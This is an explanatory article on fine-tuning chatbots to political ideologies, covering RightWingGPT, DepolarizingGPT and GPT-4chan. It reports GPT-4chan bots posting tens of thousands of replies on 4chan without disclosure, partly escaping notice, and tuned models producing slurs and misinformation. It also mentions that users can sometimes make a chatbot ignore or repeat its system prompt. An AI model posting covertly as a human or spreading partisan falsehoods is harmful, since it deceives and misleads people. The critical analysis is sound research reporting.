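# Chatbots Fine-Tuned to a Political Ideology: What the Experiments Show

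## What does it mean to fine-tune a chatbot to an ideology?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on material they choose. Since 2022, researchers, hobbyists and companies have used fine-tuning to make partisan chatbots, which express the views of one political side or fringe community. The best-known examples are RightWingGPT, which David Rozado of Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand tuned to give conservative answers, and GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from the internet forum 4chan.

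What these chatbots can prove about AI depends on where a model's answers come from, what fine-tuning changes, and how researchers quantify a model's politics.

### From base model to conversational model

Every chatbot starts as a base model. Its developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and computer code. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the developers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering people. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as more text to complete. If a user types "Should the government raise the minimum wage?", the model may well produce a second question, because questions tend to follow one another in exam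 papers and surveys.

A second phase of training turns this into a conversational model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its base model, GPT-3, on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI trained a separate model to predict those rankings and used its scores as a reward in a further round of training. Many later methods skip the separate model and train directly on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Training on rankings or pairs like these is called preference tuning.

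Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and they don't claim that it captures human values in general. So anyone who fine-tunes a chatbot to an ideology starts with a model that already reflects some people's preferences. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models and found that most of the models scored left of centre, though his data could not show whether the lean came from the original training text or from later training.

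The second phase takes far less computation than the first. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the resources used to train a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, priced at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went on the base model, and the remaining nine covered everything else, including repeated runs to find good settings. For the smaller chat version, supervised fine-tuning used 3.4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 5.9 trillion used in the first stage of training. The gap was similar at OpenAI, where the supervised stage of InstructGPT needed 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

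Someone who wants a partisan chatbot can avoid the cost of building a model by downloading a finished one, or renting access to one, and training it further. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) describes this as transfer learning, because the new training draws on the model's existing knowledge of language and the world. For example, the original training text contains many arguments both for and against a minimum wage, so fine-tuning only has to make one side the more likely reply. Training Alpaca, an early conversational model that Stanford researchers built on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama, took 52,000 examples and about three hours on eight GPUs, according to *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024). The computing for RightWingGPT cost less than $300.

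### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

Fine-tuning starts with a set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a target answer. General-purpose sets vary widely in size. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives fewer than 100,000 examples for a small chat model, while *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists more than two million. People may write the answers, collect them from published text or generate them with another model. For a partisan chatbot, the political content is in these answers, and the training algorithm is the same whatever they contain.

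For each example, the software computes a loss, a single number for how badly the model predicts the target answer. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard form:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the target answer, and θ stands for all the model's weights. The loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each target token, given the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. It is near zero when the model already assigns the target a high probability.

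Developers normally compute the loss only on the assistant's turns and mask all other tokens, as in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). The question supplies context but doesn't contribute to the loss. This choice determines whose speech the model learns to imitate. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes computing the loss on the users' turns instead, which produces a model that writes like a user.

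The software then updates each weight by working out which direction of change would lower the loss and moving the weight slightly that way. It repeats this batch by batch, and one full pass through the examples is called an epoch. Rozado used two epochs for the partisan models in his 2024 paper, as did the Olmo team for its chat models. A model trained for too many epochs starts to reproduce its examples by rote.

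Full fine-tuning changes a very large number of weights by small amounts, and the only visible effect is that some sequences of words become more probable and others less. Nobody writes a rule such as "favour free markets" into the program at any stage of fine-tuning.

An invented example illustrates the arithmetic of fine-tuning. The prompt is "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" A left-wing trainer might pair it with the target "Yes it reduces poverty", and a right-wing trainer with "No it destroys jobs". The example counts each word as one token and assumes that training uses the right-wing pair, along with many others like it.

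| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of opening with "No" | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| "it", after "No" | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| "destroys", after "No it" | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "jobs", after "No it destroys" | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| **Whole right-wing answer** | 0.004 | 0.189 |
| **Loss on the right-wing answer** | 5.52 | 1.67 |
| Probability of opening with "Yes" | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| **Whole left-wing answer** | 0.015 | 0.004 |

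Before fine-tuning, the model was nearly four times as likely to give the left-wing answer, "Yes", as the right-wing one. Afterward, it was about 47 times as likely to give the right-wing one. Fine-tuning made the right-wing answer more likely, and because the probabilities of all possible openings must add up to one, "Yes" became less likely even though no example marked it as a mistake. Hedged openings such as "Economists disagree" also became less likely, and their combined probability fell from 0.60 to 0.32. Preference tuning would use the two answers together, with the right-wing one marked as better, and would directly increase the difference between their probabilities.

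Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses to answer other questions. Training on wages may therefore shift its answers on trade unions or gun control, and only experiments can show how far this ideological generalisation goes.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning has to store and update every weight, which takes a lot of expensive memory for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to avoid this that is now standard. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are big tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction, BA, so the model computes with W₀ + BA. B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one, and training changes only these two. B starts out filled with zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

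B and A hold far fewer numbers than the full matrix because each has one short side. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they hold 98,304. In one GPT-3 set-up that Hu and colleagues report, the file for an adapted model shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Smaller models can be fine-tuned on a single processor, and *Post-Reasoning* (2026) reports using one data-centre GPU per model for LoRA fine-tuning.

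An operator can also remove the small file, called an adapter. Subtracting BA restores the original model, and the operator can then add a different pair of matrices. So one copy of a model could run both a left-wing and a right-wing chatbot, with an adapter for each.

### System prompts

A company can also give a chatbot a political slant without training it, by writing a system prompt. This is a set of instructions, such as "You are a conservative commentator. Argue for limited government," that the software places before the user's first message. In the loss formula, a system prompt changes x, the text the model works from, while fine-tuning changes θ, the weights.

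A system prompt takes little effort to write, and an operator can replace it in a minute, though the model has to process it again in every conversation. It works only while it is in the model's input, so anyone who runs the model themselves can remove it by deleting the prompt. A persistent user can also sometimes persuade the chatbot to ignore it. Fine-tuning puts the slant in the model's weights, so every copy has it, and removing it requires the original weights or another round of training.

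Users of a commercial chatbot usually see neither its system prompt nor its weights. But a system prompt is written in plain language, so an operator can publish it, a court can read it, and a curious user can sometimes get the model to repeat it. Nobody can read a political leaning off a list of weights, so an outsider has to question the model and study its answers to find one. Prompting and fine-tuning are also easy to combine, so it is impossible to tell from a slanted answer alone which of them produced it.

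### How political orientation tests work

Researchers usually question a model by giving it a political orientation test designed for people. The test presents statements or questions on subjects such as taxes, abortion and defence, offers a fixed set of answers, and converts the choices into a political position. Many tests use two axes, one running from economic left to economic right and the other covering social questions, often from libertarian to authoritarian. On the Political Compass Test, where each axis runs from −10 to 10, the 24 conversational models Rozado tested averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one, which puts the average in the left-libertarian quarter.

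Political tests ask people to tick a box, but chatbots reply in sentences, which then have to be matched to one of the boxes. Rozado automated this. His script sent each statement in a new conversation with the allowed answers, and added randomly chosen phrases before and after that asked the model to pick one. A second model, GPT-3.5, then matched the reply to an allowed answer, a task known as stance detection. For example, "On balance the benefits to low-paid workers justify it" would count as "agree". If the reply fitted none of the options, the script tried again, up to ten times, then normally left the item blank.

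The matching seems dependable for conversational models, since GPT-3.5 and Rozado chose the same answer for 93% of a sample of 119 replies. Refusals are a bigger concern. About a third of GPT-4's replies were invalid, mostly because they stated that it had no political preferences, and the script kept asking. GPT-4's score therefore describes only the replies that take a side, while a user who asks once may get a refusal. Some researchers doubt that forced choices reveal a model's views at all.

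A test-taker can score near the centre by holding mild views on everything, or by holding strong views that cancel out, such as wanting to nationalise the banks and abolish inheritance tax. Rozado's base models scored close to the centre, but their replies were often incoherent and their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those he got by picking answers at random, so they are not evidence that base models are neutral. Stance detection was also unreliable on these replies, with only 56% agreement. DepolarizingGPT, which he fine-tuned to reconcile left and right, scored closer to the centre than his partisan models because its answers were moderate. The choice of test also matters. The Nolan Test, one of the 11 he used, classed most of the conversational models as centrists when the others did not.

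### Imitating, arguing and representing

"A conservative chatbot" could mean at least three things. The chatbot could imitate how a particular community talks, argue for a conservative doctrine, or report what conservatives think, in proportion to how many hold each view. All three can be trained with the same loss function, so they differ almost entirely in their training examples.

Suppose that 40 in 100 conservative voters favour a higher minimum wage (an invented figure). A trainer who wants the model to represent them uses a random sample of their answers, in which 40% begin with "Yes" and 60% with "No". The average loss on the opening word is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, so training moves the model towards that probability. A trainer who wants an advocate removes the "Yes" answers, so training pushes the probability of "Yes" towards zero. A trainer who wants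 to imitate a forum uses whatever its members posted, which overweights the people who post most, and the model picks up their slang and insults along with their opinions.

GPT-4chan is an imitator. RightWingGPT is an advocate because Rozado decided beforehand which positions it should take, from low taxes to a larger defence budget, and selected its example answers to match. DepolarizingGPT is also an advocate, despite its name, because its training material came largely from one think tank with its own theory of how to reconcile left and right.

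Representation is the hardest of the three to get right. Researchers have begun to use models in place of survey respondents, and Barolo warns that generated text drifts towards typical answers and under-represents rare views. A political orientation test will not detect this problem, because it gives one position for the whole model. A chatbot can score exactly the same as the average conservative without reflecting that 40 in 100 conservatives disagree with the rest about the minimum wage.

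## How was RightWingGPT made, and what did it show?

RightWingGPT grew out of a test of ChatGPT. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Rozado gave it 15 political orientation tests. He typed every question into the ordinary chat window of the 9 January 2023 version and entered the replies on each test's website to get a score. Fourteen tests classed the answers as left-leaning and one as moderate. He got similar results when he repeated the tests.

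ChatGPT's answers supported higher taxes on the wealthy, more regulation of corporations, a minimum wage, abortion, gay marriage, legal marijuana and more immigration. They opposed the death penalty and favoured cuts in military spending. When Rozado asked ChatGPT directly about its politics, though, it mostly replied that it had none and that its information was neutral and factual.

In *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado suggests several possible causes. The training text probably contains a lot of writing from news organisations and universities, where most professionals lean left. The people who rated ChatGPT's answers may have been biased or followed biased instructions. OpenAI's design decisions may also have contributed. In *Q+A*, an interview with Kearns for the conservative news site Campus Reform, Rozado pointed out that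 nobody outside OpenAI could tell which of these mattered, because the company had not published the details of ChatGPT's training. But an outsider could take a closely related model, train it on a small amount of conservative text and see whether it came out with the opposite politics.

### The davinci version

In February 2023 Rozado fine-tuned davinci, a model that OpenAI allowed paying customers to train further. He placed it in the GPT-3 family in a blog post, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), but in the GPT-3.5 family in a brief a month later. In both, he described it as a close relative of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* lists a model called davinci among the company's original GPT-3 base models. If Rozado used that model, RightWingGPT started from a model with no training as an assistant, which affects how to read its results.

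The views that Rozado chose for RightWingGPT oppose ChatGPT's on most subjects.

| Subject | ChatGPT's answers, January 2023 | Views chosen for RightWingGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Business | More regulation, limits on free markets | Less regulation, free markets |
| Tax | Higher taxes on the wealthy | Low taxes |
| Drugs | Legal marijuana | Opposition to legalisation |
| Family and sex | Gay marriage, sexual liberation | Traditional family, sexual restraint |
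| Religion | Unnecessary for moral behaviour | Christian values and morality |
| Defence | Less military funding | Larger defence budget, readiness to intervene abroad |

He also wanted the model to be patriotic and willing to give up some civil liberties in exchange for protection from crime and terrorism. He described the whole package as a rough mirror image of ChatGPT. On a chart with economic views on the horizontal axis and social views on the vertical one, the mirror is the diagonal line y = −x, which runs from top left to bottom right. Folding the chart along this line moves a point at (a, b) to (−b, −a). For example, a chatbot at (−3, −5), which is moderately left-wing on economics and strongly libertarian, has its mirror image at (5, 3), which is strongly right-wing and moderately authoritarian. (These coordinates are invented.)

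Rozado picked one kind of conservatism for its contrast with ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's position determined what "right-wing" meant in this experiment. Many conservatives would object to some of RightWingGPT's views. A libertarian who wants low taxes may also want strong limits on police powers, and many on the American right oppose military intervention abroad.

Rozado started the training data with 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests, then added longer answers to open-ended political questions. The brief lists 224 of these longer answers, while the blog post, as quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, lists 489. Neither source explains the difference. Rozado curated all the answers by hand and took some of their content from common Republican positions and from conservative thinkers such as the economists Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman and the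 philosopher Roger Scruton.

Next he used another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to reword the examples, which increased their number to 5,282 pairs of prompts and answers. That is about six versions of each original if there were 843, as the blog post says, or about nine if there were 578, as the brief says. The rewording was meant to make the model respond consistently however a user phrases a question. For example, a question about whether taxes are too high might be reworded to ask whether people should keep more of what they earn, with much the same answer. The "5,000 data points" mentioned in news reports include these reworded copies, which added no new opinions to the original answers.

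The bill of less than $300 covered trial runs and testing as well as the training itself.

### What its answers looked like

Rozado evaluated RightWingGPT on tests that were not in its training data, so it could not simply reproduce answers it had trained on. It consistently gave right-of-centre answers on these tests too, so it had learned something more general than a list of 354 replies.

It is difficult to tell how far RightWingGPT generalized beyond the questions it was trained on. Nearly all political orientation tests ask about taxes, abortion, welfare and crime, so a model that has learned to oppose higher taxes in the wording of one test will probably oppose them in the wording of another. The separate tests show that RightWingGPT could handle unfamiliar questions, but most of those questions were probably on familiar topics.

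RightWingGPT became famous for landing on the opposite side from ChatGPT on a chart in Rozado's brief. The distance between them doesn't measure how far his training moved the model, because he didn't start from ChatGPT. If he started from a base model, it probably had no settled left-wing answers to overturn, since the base models he tested later scored much as random answers would. The chart is better evidence that a few hundred curated answers can give a political position to a model that lacked one.

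Rozado never released this version to the public. He could not afford to host it, though he offered access to interested researchers. He also demonstrated it privately to people he had selected, and all of them agreed that its answers leaned right. The most informative outside account comes from New York Times reporters, whom he allowed to try it. Slashdot's *Researcher Builds 'RightWingGPT' To Highlight Potential Bias In AI Systems* reproduces long excerpts from their article.

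The reporters found that RightWingGPT praised free-market capitalism and played down the consequences of climate change. Some of its statements were false or misleading, and when they asked about right-wing conspiracy theories, it produced misinformation that fitted a right-wing outlook. ChatGPT gave cautious answers about race and gender but would acknowledge that systemic racism exists, which RightWingGPT was much less likely to do.

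A political orientation test can't detect the false statements. Two chatbots that disagree with the statement "The government should do more to limit carbon emissions" would get the same score, even if one argued that the costs outweigh the benefits and the other denied that the planet is warming. It's also unclear from a few conversations with reporters where RightWingGPT's false claims came from. Some of them may have been in the curated answers, or the model may have learned a conservative manner from the examples and filled in the rest from arguments in its original training text.

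### What Rozado wanted to demonstrate

According to Kearns, Rozado built RightWingGPT to illustrate "that politically aligned AI systems are dangerous". In his brief, Rozado wrote that he wanted to show that changing the politics of an advanced AI system was possible and very cheap, and the New York Times reported that he worried about political groups and companies doing this for their own benefit. He told the newspaper that customised chatbots could create "information bubbles on steroids", because people might come to treat them as the final authority on truth, particularly when the answers confirmed what they already believed.

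The brief recommends that AI systems state well-established facts and stay neutral on most contested moral questions. RightWingGPT did neither, which fits his description of it as an example of what to avoid.

Despite its gaps, the experiment shows that one person with a few hundred dollars can fine-tune a chatbot to a political ideology. The warning about users is a separate claim that depends on a prediction about how people will behave. Rozado did not measure whether talking to RightWingGPT changed anyone's mind.

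### From one model to three

Knight (2023), in *The Politics of Language Models*, a newsletter for WIRED, mentioned the hope that AI programs with built-in political biases might help opposing camps find common ground, though he thought this would fail if the programs became weapons in the culture wars. Steve McIntosh, a political philosopher who runs the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, shared the hope. After reading about RightWingGPT, he proposed a collaboration with its creator. Fox News reported that the two planned to build a left-wing counterpart and a third model that would try to reconcile the two sides.

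The result was a free website, also called DepolarizingGPT. It answers every question with left-wing, right-wing and "integrating" responses side by side, as Rozado and McIntosh explain in *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization*. They argue that all chatbots have some bias, so it is better to label several biases openly than to claim to have none. The integrating responses are meant to do more than find a midpoint between left and right, but they admit that some fall short.

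For his 2024 paper, Rozado made the three models by fine-tuning gpt-3.5-turbo for two epochs each. He had earlier gotten similar results with davinci. The new training sets were much larger than the one for the original RightWingGPT, and most of the named sources were journalism and books.

| | LeftWingGPT | RightWingGPT | DepolarizingGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publications** | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker* and others | *National Review*, *The American Conservative* and others | Material from the Institute for Cultural Evolution |
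| **Books** | Bill McKibben, Joseph Stiglitz and others | Roger Scruton, Thomas Sowell and others | McIntosh's *Developmental Politics* |
| **Text snippets** | 34,434 | 31,848 | 14,293 |
| **Tokens** | 7.6 million | 6.8 million | 17.1 million |
| **Average tokens per snippet** | 221 | 214 | 1,196 |

The averages in the bottom row follow from the two rows above it. DepolarizingGPT had the fewest snippets but more text than the other two models combined, because its snippets were more than five times as long. Rozado did not vary the amount of data to see how much each model needed, so these figures don't show that moderation is harder to teach than partisanship.

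He no longer wrote out the political positions himself but drew them from left-leaning and right-leaning publications, which he chose using the labels of AllSides, a company that rates the political slant of American media. This makes the selection less personal, but it also means that the model's views are whatever those publications printed. *The American Conservative*, for instance, has long opposed American wars, while Rozado designed the original RightWingGPT to favour intervention. The two models may well differ on foreign policy, although they share a name and a general direction.

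All three training sets also included synthetic data. Rozado had gpt-3.5-turbo write left-leaning, right-leaning or depolarizing answers to political questions, then fine-tuned the same model on these answers. So the model could already write conservative answers on request before it was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning made it give such answers by default.

The paper does not give the share of synthetic answers in each training set. This matters because a model learns different things from magazine articles and synthetic answers. The articles contain conservative arguments but aren't replies to questions, while the synthetic examples are replies to political questions, as are the responses on a political orientation test. The synthetic answers may have caused most of the model's political shift, with the magazines contributing little besides style. Training one model on each type of data would have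 shown whether this is true.

### What the training cost

OpenAI charged for fine-tuning by the token. OpenAI gave the price for gpt-3.5-turbo as $0.008 per 1,000 tokens and multiplied this by the number of epochs. For LeftWingGPT the calculation is:

7,600,000 tokens × 2 epochs × $0.008 ÷ 1,000 = $121.60

The same calculation gives about $109 for RightWingGPT and $274 for DepolarizingGPT, or roughly $504 for all three.

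Mowshowitz (2024), in *How Chatbots became Political*, an essay for the New York Times, reported a much higher total training cost of about $2,000 for the left and right models, but did not break it down. The list price for one training run of each comes to $230.

Testing would explain very little of the gap. The 11 tests contain 401 questions, and in the main study Rozado ran each test ten times and limited replies to 100 tokens. If he did the same with the tuned models, each would have produced at most 401,000 tokens of replies. At OpenAI's price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, that is about $6 per model, and processing the questions would have cost a similar amount. Repeated training is a more likely explanation. Eight or nine runs of each model would bring the total to about $2,000, and trying out different data and settings could easily take that many. The total may also include the earlier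 davinci models.

Someone who already had Rozado's training files could have copied RightWingGPT for about $109, but starting from nothing would probably cost several times that, including failed attempts. Neither figure includes the time spent collecting and preparing the text.

OpenAI says it screened customers' training files for unsafe material, using its moderation software and a system based on GPT-4. Rozado's partisan files evidently passed this screening, which was meant to preserve the model's safety features. OpenAI's announcement mentions no check for political slant.

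### How the three models scored

Rozado gave the tuned models the same 11 tests he had given the 24 conversational models. On the four two-axis tests, RightWingGPT moved into right-leaning territory and LeftWingGPT moved in the opposite direction, an effect he calls symmetric. DepolarizingGPT was closer to the centre on average. He reports similar results on the other seven tests.

These results are stronger evidence than the davinci experiment for two reasons. First, Rozado started from gpt-3.5-turbo, a conversational model from the same family as the ChatGPT he had tested in January 2023, whose answers had leaned left on 14 of 15 tests. To produce RightWingGPT, fine-tuning had to reverse an existing lean. Second, he trained LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT almost identically, with the same starting model, the same number of epochs and similar amounts of text. The two models still moved apart,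 so the difference must come from what the texts said rather than from a general effect of fine-tuning on political text.

The direction in which the three tuned models shifted is clear, but the paper shows their positions only as points on charts and doesn't state the coordinates in the text. Readers have to estimate from the charts whether RightWingGPT is mildly or extremely conservative. Rozado gives averages, confidence intervals and significance tests for the 24 conversational models, but not for the tuned ones.

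The tests are also a poor way to judge DepolarizingGPT. Its makers would expect a score near the centre whether the model had found a position that both sides could accept or had merely split the difference, which they wanted to avoid. To tell these apart, they would need to show the answers to people on the left and right and ask whether they found them fair.

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, accepts that forced-choice tests don't reflect how people normally use chatbots. He turns to measures based on longer texts, using LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT as reference points.

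### What the design leaves out

The most important omission is a comparison with prompting. Rozado could have given the 11 tests to the original gpt-3.5-turbo with an instruction to answer as a conservative. The model would probably have scored well to the right of centre, since he had already used it to write right-leaning training examples. The comparison would have shown what 6.8 million tokens of training achieved beyond a one-line instruction. Fine-tuning might have produced more consistent answers, or a slant that was harder for users to change by prompting. It might also have made no difference to the scores, in which case the only gain would be not having to supply the instruction.

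Rozado also did not test how long the slant lasts. His software asked every question in a new conversation, so the results don't show whether RightWingGPT would remain conservative after a user had argued with it for half an hour. He didn't check whether a system prompt telling it to be neutral, or a small amount of further training on left-wing text, would undo the effect. These tests matter for his warning because a slant is much less dangerous if it disappears when a user pushes back.

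Rozado made nearly all the decisions himself. He chose the sources, produced the synthetic answers, ran the tests and checked a sample of the automated scoring. There's no sign that he tilted the results, and the model shifted in the expected direction. But another researcher might have chosen different right-wing writers and produced a populist or libertarian model. Without a second attempt, it is hard to know how much of RightWingGPT's behaviour reflects conservative writing in general and how much reflects Rozado's selection.

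Rozado said that he used different tests to train and evaluate the davinci version. The 2024 paper doesn't say whether the questions behind its synthetic answers differed from those on the 11 tests. If some were very similar, the scores would partly measure memorization. This is less of a concern than it would be for a model trained only on test questions, because the training data also included long political essays, but the paper doesn't rule it out.

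The experiment also can't explain why ChatGPT leaned left. It shows only that fine-tuning can give a model a political slant, which Rozado treats as evidence that fine-tuning could contribute to the lean of commercial models. He warns against reading his results as proof that AI companies deliberately build in their politics. He suggests that the lean could be an accidental result of the instructions given to human raters or of prevailing cultural norms. It might also have spread from ChatGPT if other companies trained their models on its answers, though he doubts that this could account for every model he tested.

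The work is now difficult to repeat exactly. OpenAI scheduled the original davinci model for shutdown in January 2024. McIntosh says in *Announcing an Update to DepolarizingGPT The 3-Answer Political AI Chatbot* that the public website's integrating answers now come from GPT-4o, so they are no longer the answers that Rozado tested. OpenAI is also winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users, according to a note dated 8 May 2026 on its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). Anyone trying the experiment for the first time will need another provider or a model they can download and train themselves.

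## What did GPT-4chan show?

Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning a model on more than three years of posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan. Unlike Rozado, who decided which positions RightWingGPT should take and collected text to match, Kilcher chose only the forum, so the model's politics came from what the board's users had written.

### Training on a forum

4chan is a message board where people post text and images without an account, almost always anonymously. The site soon deletes inactive threads, so researchers have to save them first. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), by Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, describes software that checked /pol/ every five minutes and saved each thread once it became inactive. The dataset contains 134.5 million posts in about 3.4 million threads from June 2016 to November 2019. About half the posts came from the United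 States.

Papasavva and colleagues published the dataset, which contains a great deal of hate speech, partly to help others study and detect it. 4chan moderates /pol/ very lightly, and racist and antisemitic slurs are among the most characteristic words there. The team scored the posts with Perspective, a Google tool that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is from 0 to 1, and 37% scored above 0.5. The board also had plenty of ordinary talk about elections, money and work.

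Kilcher started from GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. He trained it on this dataset for one epoch, according to *GPT-4chan*, the documentation page he posted as ykilcher. GPT-4chan had about 25,000 times as many training examples as the original RightWingGPT, which had 5,282.

The two datasets also differ in kind. Kilcher's consisted of threads in which people replied to one another, with no hand-picked answers, and he kept the thread structure so that the model would learn to write replies. A model trained on such threads learns to produce each kind of reply, such as a serious argument, a joke or a slur, about as often as it appeared on the board. Kilcher says the model's intended use is to "reproduce text according to the distribution of its input data".

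So nobody chose GPT-4chan's positions one by one, though the choice of board determined many of them. A hobbyist later announced two newer models in *GPT4chan Series Release*, trained on other 4chan boards but not on /pol/. They share a name and a website with Kilcher's model, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same politics.

GPT-4chan's political position is hard to determine exactly because Kilcher evaluated it on a general set of language-model tests and did not report a political orientation test. It therefore can't be placed on a chart beside RightWingGPT.

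People mainly noticed GPT-4chan's hateful output. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer reports entering harmless tweets into an online demo four times and getting offensive material three times. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Four trials are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that users could get abusive replies without asking for them.

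### Ten bots on /pol/

On 3 June 2022 Kilcher released a video revealing that he had let the model post on /pol/, the board it was imitating. According to The Next Web, one bot, whose posts carried the flag of the Seychelles, ran for 48 hours. Nine more ran alongside it during the second 24 hours, and together the ten posted over 15,000 replies, more than a tenth of all posts on /pol/ that day. Kilcher then made some changes and ran the bots for another day. By the end they had written over 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads.

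These figures come from Kilcher, but they are plausible. The Next Web puts the board's normal traffic at around 150,000 posts a day, so 15,000 posts would be a tenth of a day's total. Mellor's (2022) Fortune article, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, applies the 10% figure to both days of heavy posting, which is also consistent with that traffic.

Users soon became suspicious of the Seychelles account because it was posting all over the board, faster than one person could. They started threads to work out who was behind it. Some suspected a bot, while others blamed government agents or a team. The best clue was that many of its replies were blank.

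The bots posted blank replies because the model accurately imitated its training data. People on /pol/ often reply with a picture and no words. Papasavva and colleagues saved the text of posts but not the pictures, and about 3.1 million posts in their dataset have no text. These looked like empty messages in the training data, so the model learned to write them. The bots' blank posts stood out because the bots could not attach pictures.

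Kilcher said that most users did not realise other bots were posting alongside the Seychelles account. If so, nine other bots wrote thousands of political posts among people who were hunting for a bot, and largely escaped notice. Bots can pass more easily on /pol/ because posts there are usually short, and strange or incoherent ones are common, so readers have little evidence to judge by. It would be much harder for a bot to pass as a regular on a forum where people write long arguments and remember one another's names.

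No one ran a controlled test of whether users could recognize the bots' posts. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford PhD student who wrote about the affair for The Gradient (2022), found messages on Kilcher's public chat server showing that Kilcher had at first planned a paper treating the experiment as a kind of Turing test. Kilcher later dropped the idea. A proper test would have asked users to sort human posts from generated ones and counted their mistakes of both kinds. Users probably mistook many human posts for a bot's, since they kept accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher had switched his off.

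Kilcher was also pleased that the model could discuss events that happened long after its training data ended. It could probably do this because it generated each reply from the text of an existing thread. If earlier posts mentioned a new war or election, the model could reuse the names and respond in the board's usual style without any other information about the event.

### Was the model more truthful?

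Kilcher's most surprising claim, made in the video and quoted by Mellor, was that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". His evidence came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects that many people are wrong about.

In the multiple-choice task, each question comes with one true answer and several false ones, often popular misconceptions. The software calculates how probable the model finds each answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. GPT-4chan scored 0.225, so it picked the true answer 22.5% of the time. One of the benchmark's authors pointed out that random guessing scores 0.226. The difference amounts to less than one of the 817 questions, so GPT-4chan did no better than chance. A recent Anthropic model had scored 0.31.

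GPT-4chan's result looked like an improvement because GPT-J did worse than chance. A model can score below chance on this test if it has learned common misconceptions. For example, many web pages repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, so a model that predicts web text well will rate that answer as probable. The TruthfulQA paper found that larger versions of GPT-3 scored lower than smaller ones because they had picked up more of what people commonly say.

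A little arithmetic shows what forgetting does to the score. Suppose a model repeats the misconception on a share m of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score is:

0.226 × (1 − m)

If m is 0.2, the score is 0.181. If further training damages the model's memory and m falls to 0.1, the score rises to 0.203. At m = 0 it reaches 0.226, although the model has not learned a single true fact along the way. (These values of m are invented.)

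Kurenkov gives this explanation in The Gradient and says GPT-J would score even higher after training on random strings of characters. He didn't run that experiment, so forgetting is still an inference. Another possibility is that training on posts from /pol/, whose users habitually distrust conventional opinion, made popular beliefs less probable as answers. That could also raise a score from below chance, but a model that rejected the myths and favoured the truth would have scored well above 0.226.

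GPT-4chan also beat GPT-J on the version of TruthfulQA in which models write their own answers, which the TruthfulQA paper recommends over multiple choice. This is better evidence for Kilcher's claim, but the scoring rules weaken it because they count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a refusal or an irrelevant remark can pass. Kurenkov suspects that GPT-4chan scored higher by going off topic, but checking this would require reading its answers.

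Kilcher later argued that he had wanted to expose a flaw in the benchmark. The Next Web reported that he had suggested this, but Kurenkov wrote that he knew of no place where Kilcher had presented the result that way. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022), an essay on the case, accepts the argument and calls it a legitimate contribution to AI research. The argument is a fair warning against reading TruthfulQA scores as a measure of general honesty. But the Hugging Face page still describes the model as significantly outperforming GPT-J and GPT-3 on truthfulness, without mentioning that its multiple-choice score equals what guessing would score.

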